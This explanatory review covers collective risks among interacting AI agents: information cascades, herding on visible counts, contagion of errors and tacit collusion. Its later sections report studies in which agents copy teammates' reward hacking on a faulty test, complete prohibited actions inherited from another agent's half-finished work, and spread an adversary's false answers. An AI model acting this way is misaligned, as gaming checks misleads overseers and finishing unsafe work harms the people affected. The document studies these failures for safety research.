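# How interacting AI agents produce collective risks: cascades, collusion, polarisation, conventions and semantic drift

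## How one agent's output becomes another agent's input

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work in a common environment and read what the others produce, such as messages, files, votes or prices. Some groups have three or four members, while in a July 2026 incident about 1,200 agents began to cooperate. Because each agent responds to the others, the group can settle into behaviour that nobody built into any member. Much of this behaviour is harmless, but some is not. For example, every agent may repeat the same wrong answer, or prices may stay high although no seller proposed fixing them. This section starts with a single exchange, in which one agent reads another's text.

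### Agents, context and memory

A language model is a program that reads text and produces text to follow it. On its own, it answers once and stops. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads its instructions and task, calls a tool (such as a search, a program or a message to another agent), reads the result, and repeats the process until the task is finished.

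A model's context is everything it reads before it produces its next output. The context window is the maximum size of that context, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Apart from what the model learned in training, only text inside the window can affect its response. Long tasks overflow the window, and agents have two common ways to handle this. The agent can write notes, called its memory, to a file outside the window and read them back later. Or the model can summarise a nearly full window and start a new one from the summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction loses details whose importance shows only later.

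In a group, an agent's notes and summaries contain other agents' words as well as its own, so a message can shape the agent's response many steps after the agent read it, and can do so after being reworded in ways its sender never used.

### One episode, step by step

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built a software team in which it is easy to follow how one agent's output reaches another. One project-manager agent and eight coder agents run on the same model and share a work folder. Each has its own context, and none can read another's reasoning or chat history.

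An episode in such a team begins with exposure, when a coder opens a file that another coder wrote and the text enters its context. The coder's response depends on the whole context, which also includes its role, its subtask and the manager's instructions. Its output is the module it then saves. The next episode begins when a third coder opens that module. If the first file rests on a mistaken assumption, the second coder sees that assumption as finished code, without any doubts the first coder may have expressed in its reasoning.

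Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that loops of this kind can magnify slight deviations. Whether they do depends on how strongly each agent responds to the deviation it reads. Suppose each agent multiplies the deviation by a fixed factor and passes it on. A factor of 0.5 shrinks the deviation to about a thousandth of its original size after ten episodes, while a factor of 1.1 makes it nearly seven times as large after twenty. An observer watching one agent for one episode would have trouble telling a factor of 1.1 from a factor of 1, which leaves the deviation unchanged.

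### The rules that shape the loop

*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the conditions that govern these episodes into five groups: who can address whom, what is visible, the order of turns, what agents remember, and the tools and scoring rules through which they act. The main reason to study these conditions is that whoever builds the system chooses all of them, which is not true of most conditions of human social life.

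According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a subagent in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, ordinarily returns its result to the agent that called it, while the members of an agent team can message any teammate by name. The calling agent therefore has a chance to catch a subagent's mistake before it spreads, whereas a team member can pass a mistake directly to everyone else on the team.

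Pierucci and colleagues report a trial in which agents without memory browsed a simulated news feed of 48 items, reshuffled at every visit, and chose which to endorse. The researchers showed the number of likes in some conditions and hid it in others. Visible likes made an item more likely to be chosen, but only in the first few positions, and many likes had no more effect than a few. Agents almost never chose items far down the feed, however many likes they had. The full study behind this summary is an unpublished manuscript, so the result is better treated as an illustration than as a settled finding. It does show that a feed's ranking, as well as the choice to show or hide like counts, controls what information effectively reaches an agent.

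The order in which agents take turns can greatly change the outcome. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, gave 5,760 synthetic loan applications to a chain of four agents: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one decided. The researchers repeated this with the agents in all 24 possible orders. With Llama 3.1 70B, the approval rate ranged from 71.5% to 93.2% depending on the order, a difference of about 1,250 loans. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it ranged from 36.4% to 95.4%. When the four agents answered independently and a fifth combined their answers, order could not affect the result, but the smaller model then approved about 98% of applicants, whether they were good or bad credit risks.

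*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) gives a clear example of a memory rule. Its agents act as security monitors who meet in random pairs and decide whether to escalate or dismiss an alert. After each meeting, an agent records what it did, what its partner did and whether the two actions matched. It keeps only its five most recent records. These records are its only information about the rest of the population, so once it has five, one unusual partner makes up a fifth of its evidence about what others do.

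In the same experiment, scoring pulls the monitors' choices together whatever the alert contains, because the prompt tells them that matching a partner's choice earns a reward and differing brings a penalty. Agents can also have different tools. In the software team of Srinivasan and colleagues, the coders can write and edit files but the manager can only read them, so a manager that finds a fault has to ask another agent to fix it.

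### Five patterns and what feeds back in each

Pierucci and colleagues name five collective patterns that can arise from repeated episodes. In each pattern, some trace of earlier behaviour returns as input, but the kind of trace differs.

An *information cascade* is a sequence of choices in which later agents copy earlier ones and set aside their own evidence. Each copy influences the next agent because it looks like one more independent opinion. Bajaj and colleagues test for a cascade by checking whether earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence in the application does.

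In *tacit collusion*, prices or market shares stay at anti-competitive levels without an explicit agreement. When one agent cuts its price, its rivals react by matching the cut. The agent then sees their lower prices in the next round's market data, along with its own lower profit, and has less reason to cut its price again.

*Polarisation* occurs when a population divides into camps whose positions stay far apart. Agreement from an agent's own camp feeds back to it and strengthens its position. Meanwhile, according to Bisconti and colleagues, less and less information passes between the camps.

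A *convention* is a way of doing something that each agent follows because the others do, even though another way would work equally well. When a name or format works with one partner, an agent tries it with the next.

*Semantic drift* is change in the meaning of a message, term or constraint as it passes from agent to agent. Each agent paraphrases the previous agent's paraphrase, often without seeing the original.

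Two simpler processes underlie several of these patterns. Contagion is the spread of an error, instruction or behaviour from agent to agent through what they read, and a single message can be enough to spread it. Conformity is an agent's tendency to take the position it sees most others hold, so it requires a visible majority. Agents that share a model, a prompt or an input may also act alike without influencing one another, and this correlated behaviour can be mistaken for any pattern that ends in agreement.

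### Where this way of looking comes from

The title *Agentic Microphysics* borrows a word from Michel Foucault, who wrote of a "microphysics of power" in which large-scale order rests on many small local relations. The paper's method draws more on generative social science, which explains social patterns by simulating them from the bottom up. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model, the classic example, households with only mild preferences about their neighbours can end up in sharply divided districts. Joshua Epstein later made this approach a standard of proof, arguing that nobody has explained how a pattern emerges until they have generated it from explicit local rules. Pierucci and colleagues apply that standard to AI agents and add a five-stage research method for meeting it.

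They were reacting in part to catalogues of risk, including one of their own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. The catalogue also lists seven risk factors, including network effects, in which a minor change to a few agents or their connections transforms the behaviour of the whole group. Bisconti and colleagues sort risks by scale, placing semantic drift in direct exchanges among two to five agents, false consensus in groups of dozens or hundreds, and collusion in whole systems. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses imagined scenarios in electricity grids and social welfare,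 and identifies herding and tacit collusion as risks in the energy market.

Pierucci and colleagues object that such lists cover what to look for, but not which rules of interaction produce collusion, whether it needs a minimum number of agents, or whether a small change to the rules would stop it. The categories are also rather unsettled. Bisconti and colleagues call their scheme "conceptual and preliminary" and place polarisation at the level of whole systems. A few months later the same five researchers, writing as Pierucci and colleagues, put it one level down. An account based on what feeds back is easier to test, because an experimenter can remove the feedback and see whether the pattern goes away.

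### A hundred people in a square

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that group outcomes can depend on details of a group's composition that averages don't capture. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) adapted Schelling's idea that people act once enough others have acted. In Granovetter's example of a riot, a person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does.

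Imagine a hundred people in a square. One has threshold 0 and will riot unprompted, one has threshold 1, one has threshold 2, and so on up to 99. Write *F*(*x*) for the number of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) for the number rioting at step *t*. Everyone whose threshold the current riot satisfies joins at the next step, so

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

When no one is rioting, *F*(0) = 1, so the instigator breaks a window. Then *F*(1) = 2, *F*(2) = 3, and the riot grows by one person at each step until all hundred have joined.

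If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the instigator still breaks a window, but *F*(1) is now 1. Nobody will act on the sight of a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Yet the second crowd would also riot if one outsider broke another window. The two people with threshold 2 would join, then the person with threshold 3, and soon everybody.

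The example's perfectly even thresholds may look contrived, and Granovetter shows that chance gaps in them can stop the riot. If crowds of a hundred form at random from a large population with the same even spread, 37% of them contain no instigator, and another 14% contain one instigator but nobody with threshold 1. So just over half of all crowds end with one rioter or none. But sudden jumps in riot size also occur without evenly spread thresholds. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve, keeping the average at 25 and varying the spread. While the spread is narrow, the riot stops at about six people, but once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, nearly all hundred join.

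Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Inferring aggregate outcomes from individual dispositions is no safer, because testing people one at a time, with no riot in view, reveals only who has threshold 0. In both of his crowds, one person would test as an instigator and ninety-nine as peaceful citizens.

The model is only an analogy for AI agents. It assumes that thresholds are fixed and that everyone can see the whole crowd, whereas a language model's response varies from run to run and with the wording of its context. Copies of one language model may also differ less than people do. If all hundred members of the crowd had a threshold of 50, none would follow until fifty had acted for some other reason, and then the rest would follow at once.

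### What tests of single agents leave open

Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. If Granovetter's lesson about crowds also applies to AI agents, such tests are not enough to predict how a group of agents will behave. This is the field's central claim. Arithmetic about crowds cannot establish it, so researchers have to test it by comparing how the same model behaves alone and in a group.

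*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with guidelines for good behaviour. The teams met the business goals better than the same model working alone, but followed the guidelines less well.

In a follow-up, Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams of agents with lone agents using five Anthropic models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both on the data provided. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the lone agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the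 gap was about one point. In a second task, a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. A model's good score as a lone agent therefore did not predict its score in a team, and neither did a small gap on a different task.

This is not evidence for any of the five patterns, though, because the coders in the basic team could not message one another. Transcripts of the sepsis runs show that teams were less likely than lone agents to test the assembled program, to notice harm to patients, or to fix it after noticing. These three differences statistically account for 84% of the gap. Dividing the work left no agent in charge of the whole program. A group can therefore behave differently from its members working alone for reasons that have little to do with feedback.

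Magistrali and Shani's experiment comes closer to true feedback. Before introducing any hostile agents, they compared the decisions of a lone monitor with those of twelve honest monitors who met in pairs. Two of the six alerts differed only in whether one minor record was missing or had arrived. A lone agent's probabilities of dismissing these two alerts differed by 0.043. In the group, the difference grew to 0.28 and reversed, with the group more likely to dismiss the alert that a lone agent was slightly less likely to dismiss. When agents could also read their partners' stated reasons, the difference almost disappeared.

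This result comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, under a prompt that rewards agreement, and the lone agent's slight preference depended on which answer the prompt listed first. On the other alerts, where the evidence clearly favoured escalation or dismissal, the population stayed close to the lone agent's choice, so testing one agent would have been good enough for those alerts.

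## Cascades in which agents copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence

An information cascade can start among agents that reason well. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch proved this for people who choose one after another in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and Abhijit Banerjee independently built a similar model at about the same time. One example in the 1992 paper is a manuscript that is submitted to one journal after another. A referee who is unsure of its quality learns that another journal has rejected it, and sensibly leans towards rejection. The referee at a third journal learns of both rejections and leans further, although the second referee may have been influenced more by the first rejection than by the manuscript itself.

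### How two choices can settle the matter

Suppose agents decide one after another whether to adopt a new software library. The library is equally likely to be good or bad, and adopting it is worthwhile only if it is good. Each agent runs a private test, called its signal, which is right 70% of the time, and the tests err independently. Every agent sees what all the earlier agents chose, but not their test results or reasons. An agent that finds the two options equally attractive tosses a coin.

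The first agent has only its own test to go on, so it follows the result, and its choice reveals that result to the second agent. The second agent therefore knows two results, the first agent's and its own. If they agree, it makes the same choice as the first agent. If they conflict, they cancel out and it tosses a coin.

Suppose both have adopted and the third agent's test comes out negative. That result cancels the positive one behind the first adoption, so the third agent has only the second adoption left to weigh. If the library is good, the second agent adopts with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85. If it is bad, the probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.65. The chance that the library is good is therefore 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65), or about 57%, and the third agent adopts against its own test. The fourth agent can work out that the third would have adopted whatever its test showed, so it learns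 nothing from that choice. It therefore faces the same evidence as the third agent and also adopts, as does every later agent.

If the first two agents choose differently, the third is back in the first agent's position and the process starts again. Writing *p* for the accuracy of the test, the probabilities are:

| Outcome | Probability after two agents | With *p* = 0.7 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
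| Correct cascade | *p*(*p* + 1) / 2 | 0.595 | 0.753 |
| Wrong cascade | (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / 2 | 0.195 | 0.247 |
| No cascade yet | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.21 | 0 |

With each further pair of agents, the share of groups without a cascade falls to 21% of its previous value, so after ten agents only about 4 groups in 10,000 have not entered one. The rest split between right and wrong cascades in the ratio 0.595 to 0.195, so about a quarter of all groups settle permanently on the wrong answer.

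*Steering the Herd* (2025) states the general condition in terms of the public belief, which is the probability an observer would assign after seeing only the choices. An agent's private signal affects its choice only while the public belief is between 1 − *p* and *p*, here 30% and 70%. Two adoptions raise the public belief to 75%, and it stays there however many more agents adopt.

### What a vote would have found

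Copying is rational for each agent because a lone agent is right 70% of the time, while a cascade is right 75% of the time. But the group then ignores nearly all of its evidence. If three agents run their tests and vote without seeing one another's choices, the majority is right 78% of the time, which is better than a cascade of any length. With 25 independent voters, the majority is right 98% of the time.

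Bikhchandani and colleagues also compare the model with one in which agents see their predecessors' signals as well as their choices. Agents behave identically in the two versions until a cascade begins. After that, when signals are visible, an agent that chooses against its own signal still adds that signal to the shared evidence, and a long enough run of contrary signals eventually changes the group's choice. When only choices are visible, later agents never see those signals.

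The same loss makes cascades fragile. Suppose a thousand agents have adopted the library and someone then publishes one new test, also 70% accurate, with a negative result. The public belief drops from 75% to 57%, which is low enough for private signals to matter again, so the next agent whose own test is negative rejects the library. A thousand adoptions are as easy to overturn as two because both rest on the same few test results. Bikhchandani and colleagues saw this fragility as an explanation for fads, in which most people conform and then abruptly stop.

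Language-model agents may also lose evidence because each attends to only part of what it can see. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, prove for a simplified model that narrow attention keeps the effective sample size (roughly, the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as the group's belief) below a fixed limit, even as the group grows. Wide attention removes the limit only if influence runs both ways along every link and all agents have the same number of links.

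*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents end up in a cascade if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether real models do this.

### Traders that ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, ran the closest test of the original model in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a laboratory experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals, replacing the people with language models. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Agents trade one at a time, and each sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Before learning its signal, each agent states what it would do after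 a good signal and after a bad one. This makes a cascade easy to detect, because an agent that ignores its signal gives the same answer in both cases.

In the version that matches the 1992 model, the price stays at 50, so copying is the better choice once buyers outnumber sellers by two, or sellers outnumber buyers by two. This happened in about a third of decisions, but the models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time. In another version, the price moved slowly in response to trades. In that version, the finance professionals traded regardless of their signal in 12% of decisions. The models never did, although copying would have been more profitable in 37% of their decisions.

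The agents' written reasons show why. In one case from Hansen and Lee's 2026 presentation, four of the previous six agents had bought, one had sold, and the price stood at about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. Those values would be correct for the first trader in line, but given the earlier trades the correct values are 96 and 83, so the agent should buy either way. When the researchers told agents each time copying was optimal, the agents copied in nearly half of all decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money.

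People make a milder form of this mistake. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites Georg Weizsäcker's review of earlier experiments, which found that people follow their own information more often than is good for them. The trading result comes from four models released in 2024 and early 2025, so it is a weak guide to current ones. Other simulated markets have behaved quite differently. A survey of trading agents, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), compares Hansen and Lee's result with TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents in which optimism spread until it produced self-fulfilling bubbles. According to the survey, nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

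### Songs that became hits by accident

A much larger experiment found herding in all 13 models tested. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the 2006 Music Lab study, in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs in several parallel "worlds" and could not see what happened in the others. The new version used 168,480 agents and 48 newly generated songs, presented as titles and lyrics without sound. Each agent looked through the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

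For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs independently, which gave a baseline for how appealing its agents found each song. In another 16 worlds of 720 agents each, agents could see how many recommendations each song had received so far. Half of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and half listed the most recommended first. All the counts started at zero, so any large differences between worlds of the same kind must have come from chance early choices and how later agents responded to them.

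The counts moved every model's agents away from the independent baseline. By the study's measure of divergence, the agents moved on average about nine times as far as the people in the Music Lab when titles were in random order, and four times as far when titles were sorted by popularity. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in the sorted worlds predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did.

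In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds, the human groups' downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The language models showed no consistent change in either direction. More capable models strayed less from their baseline, and GPT-5 came close to the human level in the sorted worlds, but the worlds of models that strayed less did not necessarily correct themselves over time.

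The comparison with humans is loose because people in the Music Lab listened to real recordings and could sample as many as they liked. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could show how much of the gap comes from the models. Songs also have no correct answer, so a "wrong" hit here is one that the same model's agents would not have chosen independently. But the comparison between worlds with and without counts doesn't depend on the human data, and it is strong evidence that visible choices can be self-reinforcing.

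One likely reason these agents followed the crowd when the traders did not is that the traders were told how accurate their signal was and could put it straight into a formula. An agent given 48 unknown titles has only a faint preference of its own, and the recommendation count is the only hard number it sees. Consistent with this explanation, herding weakened when each agent could read the lyrics of twelve songs instead of four. Neither study tested the explanation directly.

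### Position in the feed

Popularity can also influence agents indirectly, by determining what they see first. Pierucci and colleagues set some of the like counts in advance in their news-feed trial, but an item's position mattered far more than its likes, and many likes had no more effect than a few.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a second simulated feed, in which agents engaged with 85% of ordinary posts in the top position and 0.7% of posts in eleventh place or lower. The first three posts received 70% of all actions.

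In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most models picked songs about evenly from all 48 positions when the agents saw no counts. A difference between the tasks could explain this. The song agents had to compare short titles and choose exactly four, while an agent browsing a feed can respond to the first few posts and ignore the rest. If so, position might barely affect a model's choices in one application and largely determine the same model's choices in another.

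Reshuffling the news feed at every visit also removed one way a cascade could have grown, because likes could not move an item up the feed. In a feed sorted by likes, one early like can lift an item into the few positions that agents read, where it collects more. In the song experiment, sorting by popularity increased the divergence from independent choice in 12 of the 13 models. Pierucci and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the ranking could steer many agents at once, without persuasive content or many likes.

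### Groups that can talk

In the 1992 model, evidence is lost because agents cannot show it to one another. Language-model agents exchange text, so they can usually share their evidence, for example by reporting a contrary test result. One experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) examined whether groups of agents do this.

The experiment used a design from social psychology called a hidden profile. For example, four agents might choose between two job candidates. All four know the same few points in favour of the wrong candidate, and each also knows something about the right one that the others don't. Taken together, the facts favour the right candidate. The agents discuss the decision and then vote. Anthropic ran 400 such episodes for each model, including decisions about investments and property.

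Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. With the other models, the figure was between 17% and 36%. Tossing a coin would have given 50%, so most of these groups did worse than chance, as one would expect if the shared facts decided the vote. The task itself was not difficult, since a single agent that held all the facts was right nearly every time. Being able to share evidence is therefore not enough. An agent must recognise that what it alone knows is important and press the point, and the others must give it more weight than their apparent agreement. Human groups often fail at this too. (How a visible majority sways its members is a subject of its own, which a later section takes up.)

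In Anthropic's other test, agents did worse if they believed too much of what they were told. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but because the scouts' areas overlapped, a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

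The researchers compared each listener with two simple policies, one that averaged all the reports and one that dropped a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

The two tests call for different levels of trust. An instruction to distrust other agents might help a listener deal with a liar, but it would also make a group more likely to dismiss the one member who holds the decisive fact. Anthropic concludes that no general level of trust can solve both problems. An agent needs a way to judge which source to believe on which point.

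### Inferring or deferring

Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that agents treat an earlier choice as evidence of what the other agent knew, and give it the weight that evidence deserves. But an agent might instead copy the choice without considering what the other agent knew. Both kinds of agent behave the same way in an ordinary cascade. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary how much a choice reveals about the other agent's knowledge while keeping the choice itself the same.

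Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They gave an agent a question and enough evidence to answer it, then added a message from another agent. Across five models and five sets of tasks, the message overturned 11% of the answers the agent got right without it, and 32% for the worst pairing of model and task. In 77 of the 82 reversals the researchers examined closely, the agent switched to the answer given in the message.

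This could still be inference, because a colleague's answer is some evidence, and correct messages often corrected agents that would otherwise have been wrong. But when the researchers relabelled the message as an "unverified tool output" or removed any mention of its source, the rate of reversals hardly changed on the task with enough data to judge. Telling agents to put their own evidence first did not help either. Agents that were weighing their sources should have responded at least slightly to these changes, so the results look more like deference.

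In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much weight models give to another participant's report. They had models from OpenAI and Anthropic guess which of two urns someone was drawing coloured chips from. The model saw one chip itself and read another participant's report of a second chip, then stated how reliable it thought the reporter was. Bayes' rule gives the exact value of such a report. If 70% of the chips in one urn are red and 30% in the other, a report from someone who tells the truth 80% of the time points to the right urn 62% of the time.

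The models treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the reporter, 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy, and 77% when it described a Black elementary-school boy. The evidence was the same in every case. When the game ran for twelve rounds and the models learned after each round whether the report had been true, their trust came to follow the reporter's record. By the last rounds, trust in Black and white reporters differed by less than 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in four of the five model set-ups that played the repeated game.

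A description had a large effect in Arnold and colleagues' experiment, while a source label had almost none in Gong and colleagues' experiment. The tasks may explain the difference. Arnold and colleagues had the model rate the reporter's reliability numerically before using the report, whereas an agent that only answers a question may never consider where its information came from. The results from repeated rounds suggest that models can draw inferences from other agents' reports when they see how those reports turn out.

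The likes in the news feed cannot show whether agents draw inferences from earlier choices or simply defer to them. An agent that infers might reasonably ignore the hundredth like, knowing that whoever gave it had seen the other ninety-nine, but an agent that notices only whether an item has likes would ignore it too. A better test would show agents ten matching choices and vary whether the ten choosers had seen one another's decisions. Ten independent choices are strong evidence and ten choices from a cascade are weak evidence, so an agent that infers should respond differently to the two, while one that defers should respond to both in the same way.

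An even sharper test uses a setting where correct inference means going against some of the earlier choices. Suppose agents act in groups of four, and each reports the sum of all the evidence it has, including what it learned from earlier groups. Each member of the second group includes the first group's evidence in its number, so adding up the second group's four numbers counts that evidence four times. To count it only once, a member of the third group must subtract it three times. Agents that infer will therefore move away from the first group's numbers, while agents that defer will move towards them.

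*Learning Through Imitation* describes an experiment in which people moved four at a time and faced this problem. They would have done much better by ignoring their predecessors. None of the language-model experiments described here includes such a condition.

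## How errors and bad behaviour spread from agent to agent

Contagion needs only one message, unlike a cascade, which requires later agents to see a series of earlier choices. When an agent repeats a false claim, an instruction or an example of cheating in its output or a shared file, it passes it to agents that the original source never addressed.

*Believed but Not Said* (2026) measures how false answers spread through groups of agents. When all the agents discussed questions honestly, 0.6% of them privately held a particular wrong answer at the end. When one adversarial agent introduced that answer into the chat, an average of 44.8% did. Adding honest agents reduced the effect only slightly. An adversary paired with one honest agent wrote half of the messages and persuaded 46% of its partners. In a group of ten, it wrote only a tenth of the messages, but 39% of the honest agents still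 ended up with the false answer because they helped to spread it. They also held it privately far more often than they endorsed it publicly, so reading only the chat would underestimate the spread.

### Readers and the chance of adoption

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents, a simple version is

*R* = readers per output × chance that a reader adopts what it reads and passes it on.

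Suppose five agents read each output and each has a 0.15 chance of adopting it. Then *R* = 5 × 0.15 = 0.75. On average, each step produces fewer new cases than the one before, and the whole outbreak reaches 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 agents, including the first. With eight readers and the same chance of adoption, *R* = 8 × 0.15 = 1.2. The expected number of new cases then grows by a fifth at each step, to about 6 at the tenth step and 38 at the twentieth.

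In Gong and colleagues' experiment, messages overturned correct answers 11% of the time. If the chance of adopting an error were the same, the error would need more than nine readers per output to keep spreading to more agents.

An *R* above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but not certain. With eight readers who decide independently, there is a 27% chance that none adopts the first message. Many other outbreaks die out a few steps later, bringing the total that end by chance to about 65%. A single trial in which nothing spreads is therefore weak evidence that *R* is 1 or lower.

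Individual agents also differ widely from the average. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports that hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) spread faster and further when they began with well-connected agents, while those that began at the edge of the network often did not spread. Resistant readers lower *R*. In the example with eight readers, *R* falls below 1 if more than a sixth of them never adopt the message.

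### What recovery and mutation mean for text

Like a person with an infection, an affected agent may stop spreading the problem after a while. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, September 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, therefore counts every hand-off an agent makes while it remains affected. An agent that passes work to two others an hour and stays affected for four hours makes eight hand-offs. If something corrects it after two and a half hours, it makes only five, which lowers *R* in the example above from 1.2 back to 0.75.

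An agent recovers when it notices the bad course and abandons it, or when an operator resets or isolates it. The model's weights have not changed, so removing the misleading text from the context can be a complete cure. But the agent does not become immune, and the same text may mislead it again. A reset achieves little if the agent then reopens notes or shared files that still contain the text.

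Wu and colleagues use "mutation" for the origin of an outbreak, when an agent departs from its instructions during ordinary work without having read a bad example. Even if each agent rarely does this, it can be common across a group. If it happened once in 10,000 decisions, a group that made 10,000 independent decisions would have a 63% chance of at least one such departure. Text can also mutate in the more familiar sense of changing as it spreads, because agents usually reword what they pass on. The new wording may be weaker or easier for the next reader to accept.

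### Continuing what another agent began

In their epidemic account, Wu and colleagues mainly argue that agents that seldom start a harmful act may readily finish one. They tested this with 20 simulated jobs in areas such as refunds, medical communication and software releases. Each agent faced every job in three versions. One was legitimate work, and another was a direct request to do something prohibited. In the third, the agent inherited a record of another agent's work, with the prohibited step already prepared, and was told only to continue. A Qwen model with weakened refusals wrote these records. The table gives the share of jobs in which the agent carried out the prohibited act.

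| Model | Legitimate work | Direct request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The prohibited act was the same in the last two columns, so a model's refusal of a direct request does not reliably predict what it will do with another agent's half-finished work. Most of the influence seems to come from inheriting a prepared action. When the researchers cut the inherited records short, GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of 60 trials, and in all six the shortened record still contained a complete action. DeepSeek did no harm with shortened records, but it never completed a job safely either; it stalled or ran out of time.

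These samples are small, with one run per job and version. Finding no harm in 20 legitimate jobs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%, so it doesn't show that harm is rare. Wu and colleagues also gave each agent its record directly and never let an outbreak develop, so they measured neither *R* nor whether anything could stop a spread. They did block one route of exposure. Under the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, text could pass between two test environments that looked separate, and cutting off the receiver's network prevented this. They propose training agents to reject unsafe inherited work and quarantining affected agents, but they tested neither.

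### Cheating by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports full transmission between agents in a set of 17 experiments. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

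Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third of the team agents cheated even when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

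Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a working method. If so, rejecting it removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

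That last comparison probably overstates the copying. Eleven per cent of the 191 unplanted agents is about 21, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheats must have arisen independently. Some may have been prompted by seeing honest neighbours fail the faulty test, which raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment. The smaller experiments, which changed only what the record contained, are better evidence that agents copy. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second programming problem, so cheating depends heavily on the task.

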